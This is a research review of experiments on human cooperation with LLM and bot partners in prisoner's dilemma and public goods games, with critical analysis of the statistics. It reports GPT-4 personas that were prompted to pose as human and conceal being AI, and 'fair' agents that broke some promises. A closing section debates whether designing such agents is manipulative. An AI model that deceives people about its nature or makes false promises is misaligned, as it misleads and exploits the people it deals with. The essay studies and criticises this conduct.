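Machines could use cheap talk before LLMs existed. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and found that S++, the algorithm Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used in their study of disclosure, performed best overall. But when S++ played people in four games without messages, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other in these games either.

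The researchers then extended S++ to send and respond to messages from a fixed list, and called the result S#. S++ switches between ready-made strategies, such as one designed to teach the partner to accept a fair outcome, so the researchers could give each strategy messages describing what it was doing. When choosing among strategies that could meet its payoff target, S# gave priority to those compatible with the partner's latest proposal.

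In the final study, 66 volunteers played S# and one another in three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When players could send messages at the start of each round, mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. The interface hid the partner's identity, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. The study shows that simple messages from a machine can work as well as messages from people, but it doesn't show whether they would work if people knew a machine had sent them.

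### Chatting with GPT-5.2

Unlike the volunteers who played S#, the participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment knew when they were playing an AI. In the October version, 234 people each played seven repeated games, for a total of 30 rounds per person. The researchers drew the game lengths in advance and used the same lengths for everyone.

The experiment had four groups of participants. One group played GPT-5.2 without chatting. A second chatted with it for up to three minutes before the first round of each game, and a third chatted with it for up to two minutes before every round. In the fourth group, people played each other and chatted before every round. Participants could write whatever they liked, and GPT-5.2 could draw on the conversation and the earlier rounds of the same game when choosing its moves.

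The table shows how often the human participants cooperated and how often both players cooperated in the same round.

| | The participant cooperated | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

A single chat raised people's own cooperation by 35 percentage points. Chatting before every round added only another 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.890).

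The second column depends on GPT-5.2's choices as well as people's, so it doesn't measure how willing people were to cooperate with an AI. The model rarely defected when the person cooperated, so the two columns are close in the first three rows. In the human pairs, either player could prevent joint cooperation by defecting. The figures imply that one player cooperated and the other defected in about 15% of those rounds, and that both defected in about 16%. The gap between AI and human partners is therefore 14 points for joint cooperation but only 8 for people's own cooperation.

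Chat raised people's cooperation in the first round as well as in later ones. Without chat, people cooperated in 58% of first rounds and 46% of later rounds. With one chat, these rates were 92% and 82%. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, so almost all of the first-round defections in the group without chat, which made up 42% of people's first moves, were against a cooperating partner.

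A selfish player who knew how GPT-5.2 played would usually have cooperated. The people who defected may have doubted that it would cooperate, or expected it to keep cooperating after they defected. A conversation could correct either mistake, because GPT-5.2 usually told people what it would do and how it would respond to a defection. The researchers didn't ask participants what they expected, so the experiment can't show which belief changed.

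### Estimating which strategies people used

A cooperation rate doesn't show which rule people followed when making their choices. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how common each rule was using the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011.

The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies. The March version had six: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a trigger strategy that punishes for only two rounds, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice that turned out well and changes one that turned out badly. The method assumes that each person follows one of these strategies but occasionally makes the opposite move by mistake.

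Suppose a partner cooperates in every round of a five-round game except the second, and the participant cooperates in every round except the third. Tit-for-tat predicts all five of the participant's moves. Always cooperating predicts four of them, and grim trigger predicts three, because it would also have defected in rounds four and five. If people slip 5% of the time, the probability that each strategy would produce these moves is

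- tit-for-tat: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77
- always cooperate: 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.04
- grim trigger: 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.002

The computer makes the same calculation for every participant and strategy. It then looks for the slip rate and the mix of strategies that make the whole set of observed moves most likely. In symbols, it maximises

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Pᵢ(k) ),

where πₖ is the share of people who use strategy k, and Pᵢ(k) is the probability that strategy k would produce person i's moves. The method estimates shares for a group and doesn't reveal what any one person had in mind.

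In the October version, the most common strategy among people who chatted before every round was tit-for-tat with another person and unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, this means people were more lenient with the AI than with each other.

But the partner's behaviour could also produce this difference. If the partner in the example had cooperated in all five rounds, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating would all have predicted the same five moves, so the data could not have distinguished them. GPT-5.2 rarely gave people a reason to retaliate, while human partners did so more often. A person who would have punished any defection could therefore look like an unconditional cooperator after playing the AI. The researchers acknowledge that high cooperation limits how well their estimates can separate these strategies.

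GPT-5.2's strategy depended on how often it talked with its partner. According to the March version's estimates, it played tit-for-tat 47% of the time and grim trigger 43% of the time with one chat per game. With a chat before every round, tit-for-tat rose to 66%, grim trigger fell to zero, and unconditional cooperation accounted for 22%. Akata and colleagues had found GPT-4 unforgiving after one defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but the players in those games could not talk to each other.

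### Promises, threats and who defects first

The October version also analyses what people and GPT-5.2 wrote. The researchers coded this text with a program that searches for about 1,150 phrases and variants, so the coding can be repeated exactly. The program agreed with their final labels for stated strategies in 87% of cases when they tested it on conversations they hadn't used to develop it. The two researchers had agreed with each other in 77% of cases before settling their differences.

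The table shows how often each side used several kinds of message, as a share of the chats in which people wrote something.

| | GPT-5.2, one chat | People with GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, every round | People with GPT-5.2, every round | People with people, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate | 98% | 39% | 99% | 27% | 45% |
| Threatened to punish defection | 96% | 11% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
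| Stated a rule for the game | 98% | 21% | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| Asked about the partner's strategy | 5% | 34% | 2% | 30% | 17% |
| Made a social or emotional remark | 9% | 18% | 7% | 19% | 9% |

Most of the explicit strategies came from GPT-5.2. It typically offered to cooperate and said what it would do if the participant defected, often tit-for-tat. People asked it about its plans more often than they asked each other, but they seldom stated a rule of their own.

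Anwar and Georgalos conclude that players almost always keep promises to cooperate but carry out threats only about half the time. With chat before every round, for example, players who had offered to cooperate if their partner did too kept that promise 98% of the time when the partner cooperated. After threatening to punish, players defected in 50% of the 108 cases in which their partner had defected in the previous round.

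These figures pool people and the model, but nearly all the conditional promises and threats came from the model. People made about 14 of the 558 threats in this group, so the finding that speakers carried out only half of their threats is mainly about GPT-5.2. The researchers relate the contrast between promises and threats to psychological work on how bound people feel by their commitments, but the contrast is poor evidence of that feeling when the speaker is usually an LLM.

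People kept most of their promises. In the single chat, people and GPT-5.2 made 665 promises between them, and they broke about 32 in the first round. People made about 190 of the promises, so they kept at least 83% of theirs, even if they were responsible for every broken one. In the human pairs, people cooperated 85% of the time after making a promise and 78% of the time when they had made none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

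When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had usually defected first. The model then had to choose whether to carry out its threat. With chat before every round, the person could first offer an excuse or a new promise, so the model may have left some threats unfulfilled because the two had made a new agreement. However, in another experiment, LLM agents that aimed to be fair sometimes broke their promises.

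A threat carried out half the time gives a selfish player little reason to cooperate. Suppose a partner cooperates at first and then responds to each defection by defecting with a probability of one half. Someone who always defects gets 37 points in the first round and an average of (37 + 17) / 2 = 27 in each later round, or 37 + 4 × 27 = 145 over the expected five rounds. Steady cooperation earns 150, which is only 5 points more, compared with 45 more against grim trigger. But participants who had never defected had not experienced this leniency and may have believed the model's threats.

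### How good the comparison with human partners is

The effect of chat on cooperation with GPT-5.2 is the most reliable result, because the groups with and without chat played the same game with the same model. Whether people treat an AI differently from a person is much less certain.

People cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person when they could chat before every round (p = 0.051, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 17 points). In the last three games, the gap shrank to 3.0 points (p = 0.562), with an interval of roughly −7 to 13. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person under these conditions, but experienced players could still do so slightly.

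People had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 but 40 with another person, so they may have discussed the game more fully with the AI. The two groups also played in different laboratories, so differences between the participants could have added to the gap or hidden it.

No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether 49% is low or high for people facing a silent partner in this game. Anwar and Georgalos nevertheless write that their results are consistent with a machine penalty that disappears once people can talk, and they point out that participants often defected on an AI that had opened with cooperation. But people also defect on cooperative human partners, and measuring a penalty requires comparing how often they defect on each.

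The closest figure for play between humans comes from *Negotiating cooperation under uncertainty*, a 2024 study by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same basic payoffs and continuation probability. Without communication, its participants cooperated 26% of the time, compared with 49% with GPT-5.2. However, in Dvorak and Fehrler's game, the computer translated each action into a signal that was correct 90% of the time, and payoffs followed the signal, so a cooperator could appear to have defected. This noise raises the confidence a selfish player needs before cooperating from 27% to 40%, so less cooperation would be expected with any partner.

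The errors also complicate comparisons of chat frequency. In Dvorak and Fehrler's data, people cooperated 79% of the time with one chat per game and 90% with chat in every round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people benefit from renegotiating after a defection, which GPT-5.2 made less necessary by opening with cooperation. But when one signal in ten is wrong, players can also use later chats to clear up accidental defections. Anwar and Georgalos didn't run human pairs with only one chat per game, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of repeated chat depends on having a human partner.

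### Why the March version reached a different conclusion

The March version reported on 126 people, who all played and chatted with GPT-5.2. The comparison group was 108 participants from Dvorak and Fehrler's study. The table shows how often people cooperated early and late in the series of seven games.

| | Games 1–3 | Games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 79% | 83% |
| With a person, one chat per game | 60% | 94% |
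| With GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83% | 82% |
| With a person, chat before every round | 74% | 99% |

At first, people cooperated more with GPT-5.2 than Dvorak and Fehrler's participants did with each other, but the human pairs later cooperated more. The March version interprets this as a lack of trust. It argues that people relied on rules and punishment with the AI, whereas human pairs developed social bonds.

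The pairs in the October version didn't show the same rise. People who chatted with each other before every round cooperated about 80% of the time in the last three games, compared with about 83% for those who chatted with GPT-5.2. The human pairs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment reached 99%, and the gap between them and the October human pairs is larger than any gap between human and AI partners in the October experiment. Noisy signals don't explain it, because they should have made cooperation harder for Dvorak and Fehrler's participants. Some difference in participants, laboratories or procedures apparently has a large effect, which is also a reason to be cautious about the October comparison.

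The strategy estimates in the March version are also unstable. Across all seven games with chat before every round, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators was 40% with GPT-5.2 and 31% with a person. In the last three games, the shares were 12% and 71%. The estimates support opposite conclusions depending on which games are included, and the last three games provide only ten rounds per participant.

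The March version also reported that people sent fewer emotional and social messages to the AI. When people chatted once per game, these made up 8% of their messages to GPT-5.2 and 17% of their messages to another person. When they chatted before every round, the rates were about the same. In the October analysis, people made social or emotional remarks in 19% of their chats with GPT-5.2 and 9% of their chats with a person. This analysis uses different human pairs and a different coding method, and it counts whole chats instead of single messages. People also had three times as long to write to the AI, which gave them more opportunity to say something social. After the October analysis, there is little basis for the claim that people keep their conversations with an AI strictly practical.

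The lesson in the October version is more modest. Being able to agree on a simple rule with a partner that mostly followed it seems to have helped. The researchers write that this required neither emotional language nor repeated reassurance. But they didn't compare different ways of talking, so a warmer chatbot might have done better or worse.

### Other experiments with LLM partners

The effects of opponent labels are easier to compare when the same model plays under all of them. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round prisoner's dilemma games in random order. They told participants that one opponent was a person, one an LLM and one a program with rules written by experts. GPT-4 Turbo actually played all three, under instructions to maximise its own score. The players couldn't talk.

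People cooperated 54% of the time with a partner labelled as a person and about 48% with each of the two partners labelled as machines. The differences had p-values of 0.029 for the LLM and 0.026 for the rule-based program. This is weak evidence because the researchers compared three labels and reported no correction for multiple comparisons. The differences also don't isolate a fixed attitude towards machines, because a participant who defected a little more at first may have led GPT-4 Turbo to defect, giving the participant a reason to defect again.

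The 15 men and 15 women showed different patterns. Men cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed person, 51% with the declared LLM and 42% with the rule-based program. Women cooperated more often with the rule-based program (53%) than with the LLM. The reported figure for women with the LLM, 42.4%, is probably a copying error, because it and its standard deviation are identical to those for men with the rule-based program. The overall averages imply about 44%. The groups are small, so the pattern needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

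In a questionnaire, 60% of participants considered the rule-based program more reliable than the LLM, and 63% were more eager to outscore the LLM than the program. Both opponents were the same model, so these answers reflect the labels and what happened in each participant's games. They also show that participants distinguished between kinds of AI.

Jiang and colleagues found that people cooperated less when their partner was identified as an LLM in games without talk, while Anwar and Georgalos found no such drop in games with talk. These results fit the idea that conversation removes people's reluctance to cooperate with machines, but the studies also differed in model, payoffs, length and participants. Testing the idea directly would require an experiment with human and AI partners, each with and without chat.

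Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann (2026) also study repeated play with an LLM, in *Playing prisoner's dilemma games with a large language model*. Anwar and Georgalos cite it as one of the studies that don't combine repeated play with free conversation.

In *People are highly cooperative with large language models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) study communication in games played only once. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, communication increased cooperation with LLMs in these games too. Selfish players using communication to settle on a cooperative equilibrium can't explain this, because a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium. People may feel bound by what they tell an LLM, or they may reciprocate the cooperation it leads them to expect.

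## How the machine's own strategy changes what people do

A machine that always cooperates is the easiest partner to exploit. When researchers gave GPT-4 three different personas, people cooperated much less with the persona that always cooperated than with other people. They cooperated about as much with the persona that usually cooperated but also looked after its own interests as they did with humans. In another experiment, people paid into a common pot alongside a simple bot and saw only the group's total. Neither the bot's strategy nor its label made a detectable difference.

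### Three personas built on GPT-4

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 students at five Chinese universities for *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. The *National Science Review* published the final version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, in April 2026.

Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other player got 10. A point was worth 0.06 yuan, so defecting against a cooperator earned a student 0.6 yuan more than cooperating. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages.

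Half of the students knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The other half read only that their partners might be either. In each half, one group of 144 students played one another, and each of three other groups of 144 students played one kind of agent.

All the agents ran on GPT-4 with default settings. The prompt explained the rules, calling the options A and B, and had the model work out what each choice would earn both players. The model then settled on an ideal pair of choices and wrote a message to persuade its partner. Before deciding, it reviewed the messages and its earlier rounds, and considered whether to trust the partner. The agents differed only in a short description of their character:

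- The cooperative agent wanted to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, and cared about the partner's feelings.
- The selfish agent wanted only to maximise its own payoff.
- The fair agent also wanted to maximise its own payoff, but cared about fairness and about both players' feelings and payoffs, giving more weight to its own.

The "fair" agent was therefore partly selfish. None of the prompts told the model to cooperate, defect or break a promise. They did tell it that it was human and must not reveal that it was an AI, even though half of the students already knew it was one.

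### How much each persona got people to cooperate

The table compares students' cooperation with each kind of agent to their cooperation with other students. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Cooperation compared with human pairs | 95% confidence interval | Size of gap (d) |
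|---|---|---|---|
| Told the partner's type: fair agent | 4 points lower | 13 lower to 5 higher | 0.11 |
| Told: cooperative agent | 17 points lower | 26 to 8 lower | 0.52 |
| Told: selfish agent | 27 points lower | 36 to 17 lower | 0.97 |
| Not told: fair agent | 2 points lower | 12 lower to 8 higher | 0.07 |
| Not told: cooperative agent | 6 points lower | 16 lower to 3 higher | 0.19 |
| Not told: selfish agent | 13 points lower | 22 to 3 lower | 0.46 |

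In Wang and colleagues' study, students who knew they were playing a fair agent cooperated about as much as students in human pairs (d = −0.11, p = 0.3), and the paper concludes that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. But the confidence interval includes a penalty of up to 13 points, so the study can't rule out one as large as the 7 points Dvorak and colleagues measured in the prisoner's dilemma.

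Among students who knew their partner's type, those with fair agents were in Xi'an and everyone else was in Kunming, so local differences could also have hidden or exaggerated a penalty for fair agents. In the other half of the study, the fair-agent group and the human pairs were both in Xi'an, and the gap was only 2 points, which makes the result for fair agents more believable. Location can't explain the 17-point drop with cooperative agents, because both groups in that comparison were in Kunming.

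*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that the main results were the same when students didn't know what they were playing. This is doubtful for the cooperative agents, because the gap shrank to 6 points and was significant in one of the researchers' statistical tests (p < 0.01) but not in the other (p = 0.334).

Students don't seem to have treated cooperative agents much better when they didn't know they were facing them. They kept 32% of their promises to these agents when they knew and 34% when they didn't. How students treated each other changed more. They kept 55% of their promises to each other when they knew their partners were human, but 46% when they thought they might be facing machines. Some of this could again reflect differences between cities. Dvorak and colleagues, by contrast, found no drop in cooperation when people merely knew that ChatGPT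 might be choosing.

### What the agreements were worth

Trained readers read the messages and recorded when both players had agreed to cooperate. The next table covers students who knew their partner's type. The points are estimates of average earnings after an agreement and do not appear in the paper. They assume that each player's decision to keep a promise was independent of the other's.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement | Student kept the promise | Partner kept the promise | Student's points | Partner's points |
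|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 76% | 55% | 55% | 51 | 51 |
| Fair agent | 88% | 43% | 90% | 71 | 38 |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 32% | 100% | 77 | 29 |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 21% | 28% | 46 | 41 |

(The 76% for human pairs may be a misprint, because the researchers' significance tests fit a rate of about 80%.)

Students broke 57% of their promises to fair agents and 45% of their promises to one another, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Overall cooperation was still similar, partly because fair agents reached agreements more often. A machine penalty therefore remained in promise-keeping, even with the persona that did best.

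The estimates also show that an unconditionally cooperative agent earned about 29 points per agreement, less than the 40 that each player would have earned if both had defected. Someone who used such an agent would have done better with one that always defected. The fair agent did clearly better, with 38 points, but still earned less than 40. The selfish agent earned slightly more than either, although it left the pair with the lowest total.

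Replacing a cooperative agent with a fair one raised the pair's total only slightly, from about 106 to 109 points. Most of the agent's gain came from the student, who earned 71 points instead of 77. An agent that gets people to cooperate more may therefore change how the money is divided more than it increases the total.

The researchers describe payments to students but mention none to anyone represented by an agent. Given the findings of *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, students might have cooperated more with all three agents if a person had benefited from the agents' earnings. The lack of a human beneficiary can't explain why students treated cooperative agents worse than fair ones, because it applied to both.

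### Why fair agents might do better

Self-interest doesn't explain why people cooperated more with fair agents. Defecting on a cooperative agent gained a student 10 points. A fair agent broke 9.6% of its promises, and defecting gains 30 points when the partner also defects. The expected gain after an agreement was therefore

0.904 × 10 + 0.096 × 30 ≈ 12 points.

A selfish student thus had slightly more reason to defect on a fair agent than on a cooperative one.

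Students trusted cooperative agents more than fair ones, so greater trust doesn't explain why they cooperated with fair agents either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the trustworthiness of cooperative agents at 2.4, fair agents at 1.5 and other students at −0.6. They also found the cooperative agents more likeable.

They rated cooperative agents as less intelligent than fair ones (−0.1 compared with 0.5). Perhaps people see an agent that never protects itself as naive and feel freer to exploit it. But students who didn't know their partner's type rated the two kinds of agent about equally intelligent, and they kept barely more promises to the cooperative ones, so perceived naivety is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

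Wang and colleagues propose that fair agents work by changing what people believe others do, which psychologists call a descriptive norm. After the last round, students estimated how often other participants in their group had cooperated, with a 10-yuan bonus for a correct estimate. Estimates were higher with fair agents than with cooperative agents (d = 0.52) or in human pairs (d = 0.65). Some students with cooperative agents expected other participants to return the kindness, while some expected them to exploit it. Students' beliefs about others were more strongly related to how much they cooperated than anything else the researchers measured.

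This doesn't show that the beliefs caused the cooperation. Students in human pairs saw what ten other participants chose. Students who played agents never saw another participant's choice, so they had to guess, probably starting from their own behaviour. In a study by He and colleagues, people projected in this way when they predicted a chatbot's choices. A student who had cooperated with fair agents may have assumed that others did too.

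Students who thought that 40–60% of others' choices were cooperative also cooperated significantly less with every type of agent than with people. Similarly, Karpus and colleagues found that people expected a machine to cooperate and defected anyway. Beliefs about the other participants may help people cooperate with agents, but they don't seem to remove people's reluctance.

The final paper suggests strong reciprocity as another explanation. A strong reciprocator cooperates even without personal gain but stops when others don't cooperate. The fair agent comes closest to this, and people may respond to it because many of them behave the same way. The experiment did not test this explanation separately, since the personas also led GPT-4 to write different messages.

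### Whether broken promises help

The researchers also report that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. They fitted a curve to the cooperation rates of all 432 students who knew they were playing agents. If b is the share of promises that a student's partners broke, the log-odds of cooperating (the logarithm of the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) change by

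2.87b − 9.65b² + 5.96b³.

This expression peaks at 0.24, when agents break about 18% of their promises. If people cooperated 30% of the time with an agent that never broke its word, the curve would predict about 35% cooperation at the peak and about 15% when agents break 90% of their promises. In the half of the study without labels, the initial rise was even smaller.

The curve combines all three personas. Cooperative agents kept every promise, so all 144 students who played them are at zero. Fair agents broke about a tenth of their promises and selfish agents almost three quarters. The initial rise therefore largely reflects the difference between cooperative and fair agents, who also wrote different messages and played students in different cities.

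Students with fair agents experienced an average of only 0.84 broken promises each, since they played ten rounds, reached agreements in 87.5% of them, and 9.6% of those agreements were broken. Many students would have seen none, so broken promises are unlikely to have increased cooperation much. The students may have cooperated more because of how the agent wrote or negotiated.

Comparing only students who played fair agents would help, but these agents didn't break promises at random. Readers who studied the agents' written reasoning judged that the agents mostly broke promises to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. What a student wrote could affect both the agent's choice and the student's own. A proper test would randomly assign some students to an agent that breaks its promise but is otherwise identical.

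*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* acknowledges that its findings are correlational, but it emphasizes broken promises and describes successful agents as imperfect in a human way. The data better support the simpler conclusion that people cooperated more with an agent that also considered its own interests. Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated often in repeated games with GPT-5.2, which usually kept its promises to cooperate.

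The same persona can also behave differently on another model. In simulations between agents, fair agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more promises than those based on GPT-4. A designer who copies the prompt to another model therefore can't assume it will affect people the same way.

### One bot among three people

In a group, people may not be able to tell what the machine did. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one scripted bot in a ten-round public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens per round. The computer multiplied the tokens in the common pot by 1.5 and divided them equally among the four players, so every player got back 0.375 tokens for each token anyone contributed.

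The researchers recruited participants online and analysed data from 236 of them. They told 122 that the fourth player was an AI and 114 that it was human. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. Participants weren't told which strategy it used. After each round, they saw the group's total and their own payoff, but not what each other player had given.

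The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less when the fourth player was labeled an AI. Average contributions were similar under both labels, starting at about 40–50 tokens and falling to about 30–40. People contributed an estimated 0.4 tokens less under the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. An equivalence test ruled out differences of 5 tokens or more, but the researchers had not preregistered the test or its 5-token limit.

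That margin is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the three people in a group as independent, although they all responded to the same total. There were only about 80 groups, with 13 or 14 for each combination of label and strategy. A large effect of the label is still unlikely, but the 5-token limit is less certain than the test suggests. Excluding the 44 participants who doubted what they had been told about the group didn't make the label's effect significant.

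The bot's strategy made no significant difference either. This is more surprising, since a bot that gives everything puts 100 more tokens in the pot each round than one that gives nothing. The regression may understate the effect because it controls for the total the other players gave in the previous round, and participants could notice the strategy only through that total. But the raw averages for the three strategies also differed by only a few tokens.

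After the group game, each participant played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with another member of the group. A computer simulated the partner's choice and always cooperated. About half of the participants in the human-label groups cooperated, compared with about two thirds of those who had played with an AI-labelled bot that matched the average. The label had no significant effect overall. The game was meant to test whether cooperative habits carried over, so it provides little evidence about how people would treat a machine they faced alone.

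### Why the group total can hide the machine

Suppose a participant gives 40 tokens and sees a group total of 160. The other three players, a bot and two people, may have given 40 each. Or the bot may have given 100 and the two people 10 each, or the bot nothing and the people 60 each. The participant gets the same payoff in all three cases, so they can't tell whether the bot gave a lot, which they could exploit, or gave little, which they might want to punish.

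The payoffs also weaken the effect of the label. Each token contributed costs the contributor 0.625 tokens and gives 0.375 to each of the other players. Other people therefore receive 1.125 tokens in total in a fully human group, and 0.75 if one player is a machine. A participant who didn't care at all about the machine would lose only a third of the reason to contribute, but would lose the whole reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where the machine is the only partner.

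Mutzner and colleagues similarly suggest that a human majority protects cooperation. They contrast their result with Makovi and colleagues' later experiment on rewards and punishments, in which people cooperated less when they thought all their partners were machines. An experiment that varied the number of machines and showed each player's contribution would separate the effect of the majority from the effect of hiding individual choices.

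### Label or conduct

People responded to the machine's conduct when they could see it. Students who knew they were playing machines cooperated 23 percentage points more with fair agents than with selfish ones, although this comparison also involves two cities. The machine label still mattered, because people kept more promises to each other than to fair agents, even though the fair agents were much more reliable.

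The group experiment is weaker evidence that conduct matters more than the label, despite the claim in its full title that group behaviour predicts cooperation and partner labels don't. Participants gave 1.4 tokens more in a round for every 10 more that the others had given in the previous round. But the three people in a group influence one another, so this relationship doesn't show that the others' giving caused the increase. The researchers randomly assigned only one part of the group's conduct, the bot's strategy, and it had no detectable effect. The experiment therefore found little effect of either label or strategy when nobody could tell which contribution was the machine's.

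The two studies are easy to reconcile. A machine's conduct can change how people treat it only if they can tell what it did. A label can matter even if the machine's conduct is hidden, but it matters less when people benefit from most of what a participant gives.

According to the survey *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), the remaining problem may be that people recognise a machine has cooperated but feel they owe it less in return. The survey also cites a model by Hintze and Adami in which agents that copied other players made cooperation easier to establish. The bot that matched the group's average did something similar, but it didn't measurably raise contributions among real people.

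### How people judge those who help a machine

Other people's reactions can also make cooperating with a machine less attractive. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people. In the main game, a helper decided whether to share money with a beneficiary who had none. A punisher saw the decision and could pay to take money from a helper who refused. A fourth player, the trustor, saw what the helper or the punisher had done and then decided how much money to entrust to that player.

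Bots could fill every role except trustor. The table shows how people treated human helpers when the beneficiary was a person or a bot.

| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishment of helpers who refused | 48% | 27% |
| Trust in helpers who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in helpers who refused | 14% | 27% |

Helping a bot earned people almost as much trust as helping a person. Refusing to help a bot damaged their reputation much less than refusing to help a person, and others were less likely to punish them for it. People who expect this have less reason to be generous to a machine, however well it behaves.

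Sharing raised people's trust in a bot helper by 45 percentage points, compared with 54 for a human helper. Punishers were about as harsh on bots that refused to share as on people who refused.

Makovi and colleagues also told some trustors how many people thought one should help. Under certain conditions, this tended to reduce the difference in how they treated people and bots. Because the researchers changed what people knew, this is better evidence that beliefs about norms affect behaviour than the correlation in the GPT-4 persona study. But it concerns beliefs about what others approve of, whereas the students estimated what others did.

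### Whether designing a less reliable agent is manipulative

A designer might conclude from the GPT-4 experiment that an agent should occasionally break its promises. One can object that this manipulates people, because the agent makes promises to get them to cooperate and the designer has arranged for some of those promises to be false. A student who kept an agreement that the agent broke received 10 points instead of 70.

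Defenders can reply that the fair agents broke only about one promise in ten, while students broke more than half of their promises to the same agents. An agent that never protects itself also badly serves the person it represents, as the estimated 29 points per agreement show.

These are good reasons to build an agent that can refuse to cooperate, but they don't justify false promises, because an agent can protect itself without making any. It could say that it doesn't trust the other player, decline to make an agreement, or state in advance when it would defect. It would then be as selective as the fair agent but would keep its word. People might cooperate with it just as much, since there is no good evidence that the broken promises themselves increased cooperation.

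Wang and colleagues stress that they never instructed the agents to break agreements. That matters for interpreting the experiment, but it would be a weak defence for a company that chose the prompt because it produced broken promises. A separate problem is that the researchers told the agents not to reveal that they were AIs. Some students already knew their partner's type, but the others could have asked and received a misleading answer. Wang and colleagues themselves warn in the published paper that concealing a machine's nature can be deceptive.

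People may also prefer a different agent from the one that gets them to cooperate most. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) points out that people can strongly prefer one of two agents that perform equally well. The students found cooperative agents more trustworthy and likeable than fair ones, and probably earned more from them. If people could choose which agent to deal with, many might pick the one easiest to exploit, leaving whoever it represents worse off.
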